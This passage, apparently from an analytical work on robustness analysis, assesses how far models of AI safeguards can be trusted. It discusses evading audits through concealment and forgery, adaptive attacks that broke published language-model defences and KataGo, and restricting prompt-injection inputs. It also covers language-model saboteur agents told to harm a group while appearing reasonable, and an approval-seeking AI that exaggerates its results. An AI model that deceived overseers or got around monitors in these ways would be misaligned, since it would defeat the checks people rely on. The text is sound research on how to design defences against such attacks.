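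In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (1993), Levins argued that most models are partly true and partly false. Each has a core *C*, which the modeller trusts or wants to test, and a variable part *V*, adopted for convenience. Suppose that a result *R* follows from *C* combined with *V*₁, with *V*₂, and so on. If the *V*s cover every admissible alternative, *R* follows from *C* alone. If they cover only a wide range, the modeller may conclude that *C* usually implies *R*, which Levins thought dull as mathematics but possibly good biology. Observations are used to choose the core and later to test its predictions.

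This answers the charge that Levins wanted to do without observation. But it also means that the case that *R* holds in the real world can be no stronger than the case that *C* does.

### Weisberg's procedure

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, turned Levins's idea into a procedure and illustrated it with predators and prey. In the simplest model, the numbers of prey (*V*) and predators (*P*) change as follows:

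d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

Here *r* is the growth rate of the prey, *m* the death rate of the predators, *a* the rate at which predators catch prey, and *b* the rate at which they turn captured prey into offspring. The populations average *r*/*a* predators and *m*/(*ab*) prey. A pesticide that kills both species lowers *r* and raises *m*, so the average number of predators falls and the average number of prey rises. Ecologists call this the Volterra principle. For example, if *r* is 1, *m* is 0.5, and *a* and *b* are both 0.1, the averages are 10 predators and 50 prey. A pesticide that changes *r* to 0.8 and *m* to 0.7 changes the averages to 8 predators and 70 prey.

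In the same model, both populations oscillate for ever, but the oscillations no longer last for ever once the modeller limits how many prey the environment can support. The Volterra principle still holds with that limit, since the pesticide still shifts the balance towards the prey. It also holds when the modeller limits how much each predator can eat.

In Weisberg's four-step procedure, the modeller finds a result that a varied group of models share, identifies the structure in the models that produces it, interprets this structure as something in the world, and works out which conditions would stop the structure from producing the result. The procedure yields a conditional statement that, other things being equal, the result follows if the structure is present. In the ecological case, the structure is that the number of predators depends mainly on how fast the prey grow, and the number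 of prey mainly on how fast the predators die.

Weisberg accepts that agreement among models does not confirm this statement. The confirmation comes from earlier evidence that this kind of mathematics can represent this kind of thing, which he calls low-level confirmation. Ecologists have long used differential equations successfully, so they have reason to trust what follows from them. To apply the principle to a particular lake, they must still show that the structure exists there and that nothing overrides it.

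The audit model yields a similar conditional. Other things being equal, if inspectors uncover skipped tests at a fixed rate and the expected fine exceeds the gain from skipping, developers run the test. The low-level confirmation is weaker than in ecology, since laboratory experiments on the paradox of penalties only partly supported the theory. The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that the detection rate stays fixed when developers have a reason to lower it.

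### Objections to arguing from agreement

In *Buyer beware* (2011), Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that enthusiasts have "greatly exaggerated" what robustness analysis can do, and that it is a method of discovery rather than confirmation. They argue that models are rarely independent enough, and that robust theorems cannot specify causal mechanisms. In *Robustness Redux*, Odenbaugh adds a dilemma for a modeller who worries about a false assumption and replaces it with another. If the replacement is true, the modeller could have used it from the start. If it is also false, the worry remains.

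The dilemma is too strict, because replacing one false assumption with a very different one can show that the result never depended on the details of either. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) defend their account against Odenbaugh and Alexandrova in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*. They separate substantial assumptions, which describe the causes a model is about, from tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics solvable. If a result survives a change of tractability assumptions, it is less likely to be an artefact of the mathematics. Their claim was modest from the start, and Lehtinen (2017) notes in *Derivational Robustness and Indirect Confirmation* that they had already called the method "not a straightforward confirmation procedure".

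Houkes and Vaesen (2012) raise a more damaging problem in *Robust!*. A modeller has to choose which family of models to compare, and the comparison "cannot confirm its own constraints". Their example is a set of weights joined by springs and sliding on a frictionless plane. Models with springs of different stiffness may all behave alike, but because they all assume a frictionless plane, their agreement is no evidence that the real surface has negligible friction. A modeller could avoid the problem by placing no limits on the family, but would then have to examine every conceivable model.

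Houkes and Vaesen also find low-level confirmation ambiguous. If it applies to differential equations in general, it gives no reason to choose these particular equations for predators and prey. If it applies to the particular equations, they already had much of their credibility before anyone compared models.

*Robustness analysis* (2023), by Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, distinguishes changes to a model's parameters, changes to its structure, and a switch to a different framework, such as from equations for whole populations to simulated individuals. A switch of framework gives the best reason to think the models are independent, and the Volterra principle has held up under such a switch. But Houkes and colleagues also repeat the philosopher William Wimsatt's warning about "illusory robustness", which occurs when modellers wrongly assume that their models are independent.

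The latest exchange narrows the disagreement. McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued in 2025 that agreement among models cannot raise a rational person's confidence in a result, because what follows from a set of assumptions is a matter of logic, and a perfect reasoner would already know it. Lehtinen (2026), in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, replies that real modellers are not perfect reasoners. They often cannot tell which assumptions matter until they derive the result without one of them. They then have better reason to attribute the result to the model's core assumptions. This seems right, but Lehtinen calls the gain "non-empirical confirmation", because the data support the result no better than before.

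Data can still support a result indirectly, as Lehtinen argued in 2017 with an example from climate modelling. If the core that produces the result also produces other results that match observations, those observations indirectly support the first result. For example, an audit model would gain such support if its assumptions about fines and inspectors also correctly predicted how firms respond to tax inspections. The simulations of AI safeguards described above have little support of this kind, because their payoffs are largely invented.

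Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, discusses a case close to that of a safeguard, in which someone infers that an intervention will eradicate a disease because several epidemiological models all predict it. The models' agreement concerns what happens "in model land". Even if the intervention does work, that alone does not explain why the models predict this. The explanation must add that the models are adequate for finding out whether it works, just as a reading on a bathroom scale reflects someone's weight only if the scale works. Anyone relying on the agreement therefore needs some reason beyond the agreement itself to believe that the models are adequate.

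### What one toy model can show

Many conclusions about safeguards come from a single model, so they cannot be supported by agreement among models. The economist Robert Sugden has an influential account of how one toy model can still be informative. As Sjölin Wirling explains in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, Sugden compares a good toy model to a realistic novel. The people and places are invented, but they fit together, and what happens is plausible given what they are like. Such a world is credible, and others have taken a model's credibility as evidence that its result is possible. On this view, Schelling's model shows that a city could become segregated even if its residents would accept mixed neighbourhoods. That refutes the hypothesis that segregation always requires racist preferences, even if such preferences did segregate Chicago.

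Reutlinger and colleagues call this "how-possibly understanding" and contrast it with understanding how something actually came about. They think a toy model can sometimes provide the latter if it is embedded in a well-confirmed theory. Physicists know how air resistance combines with gravity, so a model without air still captures one of the forces on a falling leaf. An autonomous toy model is not embedded in such a theory. Nobody knows how mild preferences about neighbours combine with income, housing policy and institutional discrimination, so it is unclear how much Schelling's mechanism contributes in any real city.

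Models of AI safeguards are autonomous in this sense. No confirmed theory describes how fines combine with competition, reputation and political pressure inside an AI company, so the audit model can at best explain how inspections could deter a developer. If developers in some country started running their tests, the model would not establish that inspections were the reason.

Sjölin Wirling doubts that credibility is enough even to show that something is possible, since a credible story can describe an impossible world. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police arrest people for crimes that psychics have foreseen. The plot is coherent, but such foresight may be impossible. An early science-fiction story about a disturbance in the ether would have seemed credible to readers who did not know that physicists had abandoned the ether. Credibility is therefore a guide to possibility only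 for someone with the right background knowledge, and Sjölin Wirling finds that nobody has specified what that knowledge is. Knowledge of the laws of nature isn't sufficient, since nobody needed Schelling's model to learn that segregation without racist preferences is physically possible.

The simulated media market includes a news outlet that is right 90 percent of the time. Such an outlet is possible in principle, but a government would want to know whether reporters could reach 90 percent with the access and staff they are likely to get. The simulation's internal coherence doesn't help settle this, because the figure is an assumption. Someone who knows how journalists investigate software would have to answer the question.

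### Toy models in policy

Rubin and Šešelja, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, debate whether policymakers should use deliberately simplified models. Rubin argues that they should, for two purposes, one of which is to find counterexamples to plausible generalisations. Many people assume, for instance, that industry funding corrupts science by corrupting scientists. In a model by Holman and Bruner, companies fund researchers whose legitimate methods happen to favour industry. These researchers publish more and train more students, so their methods spread through the field, although no researcher changes methods. If science can go wrong in this way, rules about conflicts of interest will not be enough.

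The other purpose is to find pitfalls in a proposed policy. Rubin describes a model in which only some companies follow a fair-hiring rule that requires their new staff to reflect the mix of applicants across all companies. People from a group that faces discrimination apply mainly to the companies that follow the rule. Suppose the group makes up 30 percent of all applicants but 45 percent of applicants to those companies. Those companies still hire only 30 percent of their new staff from the group, and the other companies can hire an even smaller share. If half of all companies comply, the policy therefore achieves less than half of its intended effect. AI rules that bind only some developers could fall short in similar ways. Rubin would take such a result seriously if the simulated people seem to behave as real people do, but opposes basing policy on simple models alone.

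Šešelja replies that a model needs a demonstrated link to the situation that the policy concerns. People have used Hong and Page's model, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability", to argue for favouring diverse groups over experts, but the result can fail when modellers represent expertise more realistically. Schelling's result is very stable, yet it is a poor basis for housing policy because the model leaves out institutional racism. Šešelja argues that stability across a group of models is not enough, because the models may all share an unrealistic assumption and the result may depend on it. The remedy is to use knowledge of the real situation to decide which assumptions to vary and what values to give the parameters, and then to compare the results with experiments or observations. A model that has passed only a plausibility check can still suggest a hypothesis worth investigating.

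The two positions are close in practice, since both allow an untested model to raise a concern that others then investigate. For safeguards, it matters a good deal whether a toy model suggests that a loophole exists or that none does. A regulator can look for a suspected loophole and lose some time if the alarm is false, but may stop looking if the model suggests there is nothing to find.

### Possibility claims and universal claims

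A single credible model can support a possibility claim such as "this mechanism can deter cheating", which is true if the mechanism deters cheating in at least one realistic situation. "This mechanism resists adversaries" is a universal claim, because it covers every adversary in the stated class and every stated environment. Models that leave out an attack provide no evidence about that attack, however many of them there are.

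In the original audit model, inspectors uncover every skipped test, and the expected fine of 0.3 × 50 = 15 exceeds the gain of 10 from skipping, so the developer runs the test.

Now consider a very different model with a large population of developers who don't know the inspection rate or the fine. From time to time, each compares its profit with another's and copies whoever is doing better. If *x* is the share of developers who skip the test, it changes at the rate

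d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(10 − 15) = −5*x*(1 − *x*).

This is negative whenever some developers skip and others don't, so skipping dies out. The models belong to different frameworks and differ in the number of developers, what the developers know and how they decide, but the audit works in all of them.

In both models, however, developers can only run the test or skip it. Suppose a developer can also spend 2 on forging a test report, and inspectors detect only 40 percent of forgeries. Skipping the test and forging the report is then worth 10 − 2 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 50 = 2, compared with 0 for running the test.

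| Options open to developers | One developer who calculates | Many developers who imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Test or skip | Runs the test | Skipping dies out |
| Test, skip, or skip and forge | Forges the report | Forging spreads once a few developers try it |

Both models now predict that the audit fails. Their earlier agreement was evidence that the result did not depend on whether developers calculate or imitate, but it was not evidence about forgery, because both models assumed that inspectors uncover every skipped test. In Levins's terms, that assumption was in the core, and the way developers decide was the variable part. More models that varied only how developers decide would also have agreed, without testing the core.

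Putting the attack into the model would help more. If inspectors detect a share *f* of forgeries, the audit deters forgers when 2 + 0.3 × *f* × 50 > 10, that is, when *f* exceeds about 0.53. A regulator could measure this share by mixing forged reports with genuine ones and asking inspectors to sort them. That would provide the kind of empirical link Šešelja asks for, but only for the forgeries the regulator thought of.

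Published models share omissions too. The three evolutionary games described above have different players and payoffs, but none lets a cheater disguise a violation. Together they support the claim that reputation and penalties can sustain good behaviour if observers can recognise bad behaviour, but not that these safeguards work against companies that hide what they do.

An omission of this sort does more harm in a study of safeguards than in ecology. Levins could settle for concluding that a core usually implies a result, because predators and prey don't search for the cases that ecologists left out, whereas an adaptive adversary does. If an audit catches 99 of 100 ways to cheat, it usually works in Levins's sense, but a developer who knows all 100 will choose the one it misses.

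## How completely must the adversary be specified?

A researcher who calls a safeguard robust has to specify the adversary completely enough to include the attack an informed cheater would choose. A list of known attacks rarely includes it. Tit for tat, a strategy for a simple game of cooperation, had a reputation for robustness for more than 20 years before a team of colluding players won a tournament against it. The Go program KataGo had been public for about three years before anyone published a reliable way for a weak player to beat it. Both had done well against many opponents, but few of them had been looking for a weakness.

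### Three ways to specify an attacker

Researchers can specify an adversary class by listing strategies, by running a search procedure with a fixed budget, or by limiting the attacker's resources and covering every strategy within the limit. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes all three. Many tests of defences for language models reuse a fixed set of known attacks. Others run a general-purpose search with little computing power. Cryptographers usually define security against every attacker who satisfies some computational assumption.

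An adversary that follows a fixed list of strategies is the easiest kind to run. For instance, the dishonest host in the simulated town by Hyland-Wood and colleagues had three scripted tricks. A safeguard that passes such a test has withstood the strategies on the list. The result is evidence about other strategies only to the extent that they resemble the listed ones, and an adaptive adversary has a strong incentive to choose one that doesn't.

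In a search, a program or a person tries an attack, sees how well it works, changes it and tries again until the budget runs out. A search can find attacks that no researcher had imagined, so a pass is more informative. But a pass still means only that this search, from this starting point and with this budget, found no attack that worked, and there may be one that the search was bad at finding.

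A resource limit also covers strategies nobody has thought of. Cryptographers often consider every attacker who runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. A pass means that no attacker within the limit can succeed, except with negligible probability. Establishing this takes a proof, because there are too many possible attackers to test. The proof normally assumes that some calculation is hard, and it doesn't cover an attacker who steals the key. Nasr and colleagues distinguish this kind of security from that of a defence that takes an attacker only a day to break on a cluster of graphics processors.

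The specification also has to include what the attacker knows. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a principle that dates to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. A safeguard on a language model can withstand an attacker who sees only the model's final output and still fail against one who can inspect its internals.

### Concealment in the audit model

Forging test reports, which defeated the audit earlier, is only one way a developer can lower the chance of detection. Suppose another form of concealment costs 3 and cuts the detection rate from 1 to 0.4. The expected fine falls from 15 to 0.3 × 0.4 × 50 = 6. Skipping the test then earns the developer 10 − 3 − 6 = 1, so the developer skips it.

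The regulator can deter this method by inspecting more often. At an inspection probability of 0.35, concealment and the expected fine together cost 3 + 0.35 × 0.4 × 50 = 10, so any higher probability deters the developer. But suppose the developer then finds a method that costs 4 and cuts the detection rate to 0.2. At an inspection probability of 0.35, cheating now earns 10 − 4 − 3.5 = 2.5, which is more than the old method earned before the regulator raised the probability. The regulator has to raise it above 0.6 to deter the new method.

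To cover every method at once, the regulator needs an assumption about how much concealment money can buy. Write *k* for the amount spent on concealment and *d* for the detection rate that remains. With the original inspection rate of 0.3, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*k* + 15*d* ≥ 10.

Suppose that each unit of money spent on concealment lowers the detection rate by at most *s*. A developer who spends *k* then faces a detection rate of at least 1 − *sk*, so cheating costs at least *k* + 15(1 − *sk*) in total. This bound is linear in *k*, so its minimum is either 15, with no concealment, or 1/*s*, with complete concealment. If *s* is below 0.1, both values exceed 10, and the audit deters a developer who would gain 10 from cheating, whatever method of concealment it uses. In the example, 3 units of money lowered the detection rate by 0.6, or 0.2 per unit, which is twice that limit.

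With this claim, the regulator no longer has to think of every trick. But somebody has to justify the figure of 0.1, much as a cryptographer has to justify the assumption that a calculation is hard. And if concealment becomes easier, the claim may become false even if the audit stays the same.

### The weakest layer

A safeguard's average performance across its parts can overstate how well it deters a developer who can choose which part to face. Suppose that four verification layers each detect a violation with probability 0.9 and a fifth does so with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.78. In the audit model, where an inspection takes place with probability 0.3, this average gives an expected fine of 0.3 × 0.78 × 50 = 11.7, enough to deter a developer who gains 10. But a developer who can choose the layer will choose the fifth, where the expected fine is only 0.3 × 0.3 × 50 = 4.5, too little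 to deter it.

The same five numbers can also describe a much stronger safeguard. If every violation must get past all five layers, and the layers work independently, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.1⁴ × 0.7, or 0.00007.

| What the cheater can do | Chance of detection if inspected | Expected fine | A developer who gains 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces one layer, picked at random | 0.78 | 11.7 | Runs the test |
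| Chooses which layer to face | 0.3 | 4.5 | Skips the test |
| Has to get past all five | 0.99993 | 15.0 | Runs the test |

To judge whether the safeguard works, a researcher therefore needs to know which routes are open to the cheater as well as the detection rates. If the cheater can choose, perfecting the four good layers would raise the average detection rate to 0.86 but wouldn't make the cheater more likely to be caught, because it would still take the weak route.

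*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways for states to check one another's large-scale AI development, with the aim that a cheater would have to get past all six. They are security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that record signs of activity such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A full version of each method could verify compliance by itself, so a weakness in one would not give a cheater a way round the other five.

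If inspectors fitted devices and sensors only in the data centres they knew about, a state could avoid both by using a hidden data centre, and would have to worry only about its own staff and foreign spies. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of those remaining checks as unclear, and they expect that cheaters could get round the chip and device layers until much more research is done. It is also hard to guarantee that the checks would fail independently. A small, loyal workforce would weaken both whistleblower programmes and interviews, so multiplying their separate failure rates would understate the chance that both fail.

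### Tit for tat and its later opponents

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. In the iterated game, the same two players play many rounds and can respond to earlier moves.

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and ran each program against all the others. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and a second with 63. Axelrod recalls on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that he saw tit for tat was "quite robust" and then analysed mathematically how cooperation based on reciprocity can resist invasion by mutant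 strategies.

The tournaments tested tit for tat against a set of programs that suited it. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 percent of the runs, and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31 percent. The programs cooperated 75 percent of the time on average. Many entrants knew the result of the first tournament and designed programs to resemble tit for tat or to cooperate well with programs like it.

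Tit for tat was still the most frequent winner when up to four newer strategies joined the field, but four additions barely change a field of 63. When Knight and colleagues added all 209 newer strategies in their collection, the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. Eleven of the 15 strategies above it were developed by machine training. Tit for tat also loses its lead if players occasionally make the wrong move by accident, because one slip can set off a long series of retaliations.

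*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) examined 195 strategies in 45,600 tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament. According to the paper, many claims in this field that a strategy is superior came from testing it against a few somewhat arbitrarily chosen opponents.

Axelrod's rules let each person enter one program, but the organisers of a 2004 anniversary tournament invited researchers to enter several. Rogers, Dash and colleagues used this to win, as they describe in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (2007). They entered four teams of 28 players each. The players couldn't communicate, so each began every match with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. Ordinary members who recognised their team's leader then cooperated while the leader defected,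 which gave the leader 5 points a round. Ordinary members always defected against strangers. The winning leader scored 13 percent more than the best player from outside the teams.

In one experiment by Rogers and colleagues, a leader with four helpers won against 18 other players in a game with accidental moves, averaging 2.57 points a round. An ordinary tit-for-tat player in the same field averaged 2.10 and came 11th of 23. The leader also played tit for tat against everyone except its helpers, so it won because of their help and not because it had a better strategy. Axelrod's rules excluded this kind of collusion, so it was outside the class of adversaries he had tested.

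In 2005, the organisers limited each institution to 20 players, and the team again won the event that included accidental moves, by 5 percent. Other researchers proposed eliminating the lowest-scoring players, hoping to remove the helpers who sacrificed themselves. These formats relied on the adversary's helpers being poor players, and they worked moderately well when nobody made accidental moves. When players did make them, the helpers scored well because they recognised one another and didn't retaliate over slips. With one such format, teams of three or more won every tournament that Rogers and colleagues simulated.

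The next attack needed no helpers and no change in the rules. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of strategies that remember only the previous round. One of them cooperates with probability 11/13 if both players have just cooperated, 1/2 if only the opponent defected, 7/26 if only it defected itself, and 0 if both defected. In the long run, this forces a fixed relation between the average scores *X* of the player who uses it and *Y* of the opponent:

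*X* − 1 = 3(*Y* − 1).

The extortioner's score per round is three times as far above 1 as the opponent's. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it 1.91 a round and the extortioner 3.73. Press and Dyson simulated a similar strategy against opponents who kept making small changes to raise their own scores, and all of them ended up cooperating fully with the extortioner.

Tit for tat is the fair member of the same family because it forces the two scores to be equal. When it plays the extortioner above, both relations must hold, which is possible only if both players earn 1. The extortioner therefore cannot outscore tit for tat, but it keeps both scores below the 3 that each player would earn by cooperating.

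How much this harms tit for tat depends on how harm is measured. In a game without accidental moves, tit for tat never finishes more than 5 points behind its opponent, however long the game lasts. It answers each defection with one of its own in the next round, so the opponent is never more than one defection ahead, which is worth 5 points. This limit holds against every possible opponent, including colluders, extortioners and players with unlimited memory, so no later discovery could have refuted it. But tit for tat can stay close to its opponent and still score poorly.

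Extortioners aren't dangerous in every setting either. Glynatsi and colleagues find that strategies of this type usually do badly in tournaments. *The Art of War*, a later study of such strategies in populations, reports that Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed them to be generally unstable when strategies evolve, though they can be effective if players can identify their opponents. Extortion is therefore a bigger problem for someone who faces one persistent opponent than for someone who meets many different ones.

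### Superhuman Go programs

Go gives a similar lesson about searches. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned by playing an enormous number of games against itself, which was already a very large search for weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a different search, in which an adversary trained only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and was rewarded for beating that one opponent. The adversary could feed positions to KataGo's neural network and see the output, but had no access to the network's weights.

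Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

But when Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against the patched version, it won all 1,048 games in which KataGo played without look-ahead. It still won 95.7 percent when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. Training it took about 14 percent as much computing power as training KataGo. It is generally a poor player, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers,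 an expert player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without help from a computer to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. Practice on such positions cut the original adversary's win rate to 0, but retraining the adversary brought it back to 92 percent, using 8 percent of the computing power that had gone into the defence. The second defence was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers, but the ninth attacker won 42 percent of games against it even when the defender used 65,536 steps of search per move. Another attacker, trained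 separately with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent when the defender used 512 steps. The third defence, replacing KataGo's type of neural network with another, didn't remove the weakness either.

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, reports that one later attack won 65 percent of games against a defended KataGo using 4,096 search steps, but only 27 percent when KataGo used 65,536. More search is a partial defence, but it makes play much slower.

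The nine rounds also show how a search for attacks can make a system look more robust than the rest when it isn't. Three of the defenders held up well against the attackers trained to beat them. But the ninth attacker beat these three as well, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

An attack that succeeds with 5 percent of the defender's computing power proves that 5 percent is enough. If a search finds no such attack, 5 percent may still be enough, because a better search might find one.

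### Attackers that adapt and attackers that give up

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported testing 12 published defences for language models against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker acts after the defence is fixed. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of the majority had found success rates near zero.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that optimises its attacks against each new defence of an AI agent, suggests that a designer can take moves away from the adversary instead of trying to list all the ways of making them. The most robust defences in its tests restrict where the inputs to an agent's tools may come from, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. Such a rule might let an agent send an email only to an address that its user supplied. A malicious web page then cannot supply the address,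 however an attacker words it.

Simulations of institutions often have the opposite problem, in that the attackers hardly attack. In one experiment, ten language-model agents made decisions about shared investments over 30 rounds, either by direct vote, through elected representatives, or by delegating their votes to others. Some of the agents had instructions to reduce the group's resources while appearing reasonable. The share of these saboteurs ranged from 0 to 90 percent, and the group's decisions broke down only when it was very high.

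The saboteurs drifted towards cooperation despite their instructions, which makes the result less impressive for democracy. Suppose a saboteur follows its instructions in one round out of five. A group of ten with five saboteurs then has, on average, one active saboteur per round. The experiment would be reported as a test against 50 percent sabotage, but the voting rules would have faced only about 10 percent. The researchers recognised the problem and presented the work as a demonstration of a method, not as evidence that the institutions are robust.

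Before testing a safeguard, a researcher can check whether the saboteurs are able to do damage by first placing the same saboteurs in a group with no protection, such as one where a randomly chosen agent decides alone. If they do little damage there, their failure to damage a democracy is not evidence that voting stopped them. A milder version of this doubt applies to *Institutional AI*, where the firms had a reason to evade sanctions but no instruction to look for gaps in the detector.

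Search can also produce attackers that stay hostile. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026), groups of AI agents discuss chess moves while an imposter misleads them using a strategy found by evolutionary search. The paper argues that such attacks are needed to expose brittle detectors.

### Three hundred failed attempts

Researchers often report that no attack succeeded in some number of attempts. By the rule of three, if *n* independent attempts all fail, the success rate is at most about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For example, 300 failures put the limit at about 1 percent. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that all 300 would fail would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, and a higher success rate would make that even less likely. The general limit comes from solving (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 for a small success rate *r*.

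The rule applies only to further attempts drawn in the same way. The first Go adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched KataGo, so the rule put its win rate at no more than about 0.3 percent. That bound was sound for that adversary, but the retrained adversary then won all 1,048 of its games. An adaptive adversary learns from its failures, so its next attempt doesn't come from the same distribution as the last 300.

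The attempts also have to be independent. Researchers might test ten ideas for an attack, each in 30 wordings, and see all 300 attempts fail. If an idea works either in every wording or in none, they have learned only that ten ideas failed. The upper limit for the share of ideas that work is then about 26 percent, rather than the 1 percent that 300 independent attempts would give.

Even a valid limit of 1 percent per attempt may be too high. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at that rate has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. How many attempts an attacker can make depends on what happens after a failure. A developer that loses its licence the first time an inspector finds a forged report can't make 100 attempts, but someone who sends malicious emails to an AI agent may be able to make thousands.

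### What a bounded claim is good for

Someone can always think of an attack that the researchers left out, so the unqualified claim that a safeguard resists adversaries is worthless. A robustness claim can still be useful if it states its limits, because people can often tell whether the adversaries they face are within those limits.

Money is one such limit. No developer in the audit model would spend more than 10 on concealment, because skipping the test gains only 10. The regulator can therefore ignore every method that costs more than that, including methods nobody has invented yet. For cheaper methods, the regulator has to assume that each unit of money spent lowers the detection rate by less than 0.1. It can try to disprove this assumption by paying outside experts to hide skipped tests from the inspectors. If one of them finds a method that costs 3 and lowers the detection rate to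 0.4, the regulator learns that the assumption is false and that inspecting with a probability above 0.35 would deter developers from using this method.

A defence that can be broken can still be worth having if breaking it takes much more computing power. The first successful attack on KataGo took 20.4 days of training on a single graphics processor. The attack on the patched version took the equivalent of 2,223 days, although part of that went into learning to beat KataGo when it looks ahead. An increase of this size would stop most people who wanted to cheat in an online game, but it would be little protection if the prize were large. Tseng and colleagues therefore treat the computing power needed to train a winning attacker as one of their definitions of robustness.

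Bounded claims also allow fair comparisons. If two safeguards face the same search with the same budget and only one fails, a regulator has a reason to prefer the other, even though a stronger search might defeat both. The comparison is less informative when the attack was designed for only one of the safeguards, since the other may have passed because nobody tried to break it.

A bounded claim is least useful when the adversary's potential gain has no obvious limit. A company that skips a test to save money has a limited reason to cheat, but a government that expects a decisive military advantage from secret AI development might spend almost anything to hide it. The spending limit then rules out very little, so the case for the safeguard has to depend on removing moves available to the adversary, as *AutoDojo*'s strongest defences do, or on requiring the adversary to pass several checks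 that no single trick can defeat all at once.

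## What does a mathematical proof about a safeguard guarantee?

A mathematical proof guarantees that a safeguard has a stated property in every case its assumptions allow. It doesn't guarantee that this property is the one people need, that the assumptions are true, or that engineers built what the mathematicians analysed. In 2017, two researchers broke Wi-Fi encryption without contradicting the proofs of its security. Still, proofs can rule out whole classes of failure. A study of three formally verified systems found 16 bugs, none in the protocols the proofs covered.

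### Every case within the assumptions

A simulation can miss an attack that falls between the cases a researcher runs. The earlier method of concealment costs 3 and cuts the detection rate to 0.4 and the expected fine to 6. Suppose that spending less achieves nothing and spending more has no further effect. A researcher who simulates spending of 0, 5 and 10 finds that a developer who skips the test loses 5, 1 and 6 respectively, and may conclude that concealment never pays. But a developer who skips the test and spends exactly 3 on concealment gains 1.

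A proof that concealment never pays would have to cover that case, so it would fail. If the regulator raises the fine to 60, the proof succeeds. A developer who spends less than 3 then faces an expected fine of 18, and one who spends 3 or more loses at least 3 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 60 = 10.2. These two calculations cover every possible amount, and both losses exceed the gain of 10. Impossibility theorems use the same kind of reasoning to show that no safeguard of a certain type can work.

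The new audit could still disappoint the regulator in three ways:

- **The wrong property.** Developers will run the test, but the regulator wants safe systems, and a dangerous system may pass.
- **A false assumption.** Some method of concealment may push the detection rate below 0.4.
- **A faulty build.** If the inspectors' software picks names from an old register, new developers face an inspection probability of 0 instead of 0.3.

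### The Two Genie Game

The village in Lewis-Sandy's game has an approval-seeking genie, which resembles an AI system trained on users' ratings, and an auditing genie. The main result is that, under certain conditions, use of the auditing genie has a tipping point. Once enough villagers use it, the others are very likely to follow.

Some of Lewis-Sandy's settings show how this works. The amount by which the approval-seeking genie exaggerates its results counts as 1, and the other values are measured in the same unit. A villager gets 0.1 less private benefit from the auditing genie but values the harm it prevents at 1. Villagers who don't yet know how the genies perform believe the whole exaggeration and underrate the auditing genie by 0.3, so it looks worse to them by 0.4 (−0.1 + 1 − 1 − 0.3 = −0.4). Informed villagers see through 0.8 of the exaggeration and no longer underrate the auditing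 genie, so it looks better to them by 0.7 (−0.1 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.7).

Villagers become informed once the share of the village using the auditing genie, *x*, reaches their personal threshold. Half of them have a threshold below 0.3. On average, the auditing genie's apparent advantage is

−0.4 + 1.1 × *x*²/(0.09 + *x*²),

which is negative until *x* reaches about 0.23. From time to time, villagers compare genies with someone who uses the other one, and they tend to switch if the other looks better. Suppose that there are 20 villagers and that a genie that looks better by 0.1 wins such a comparison 73 percent of the time. Lewis-Sandy's formula then gives these chances:

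| Villagers who start with the auditing genie | Chance that all 20 end up with it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

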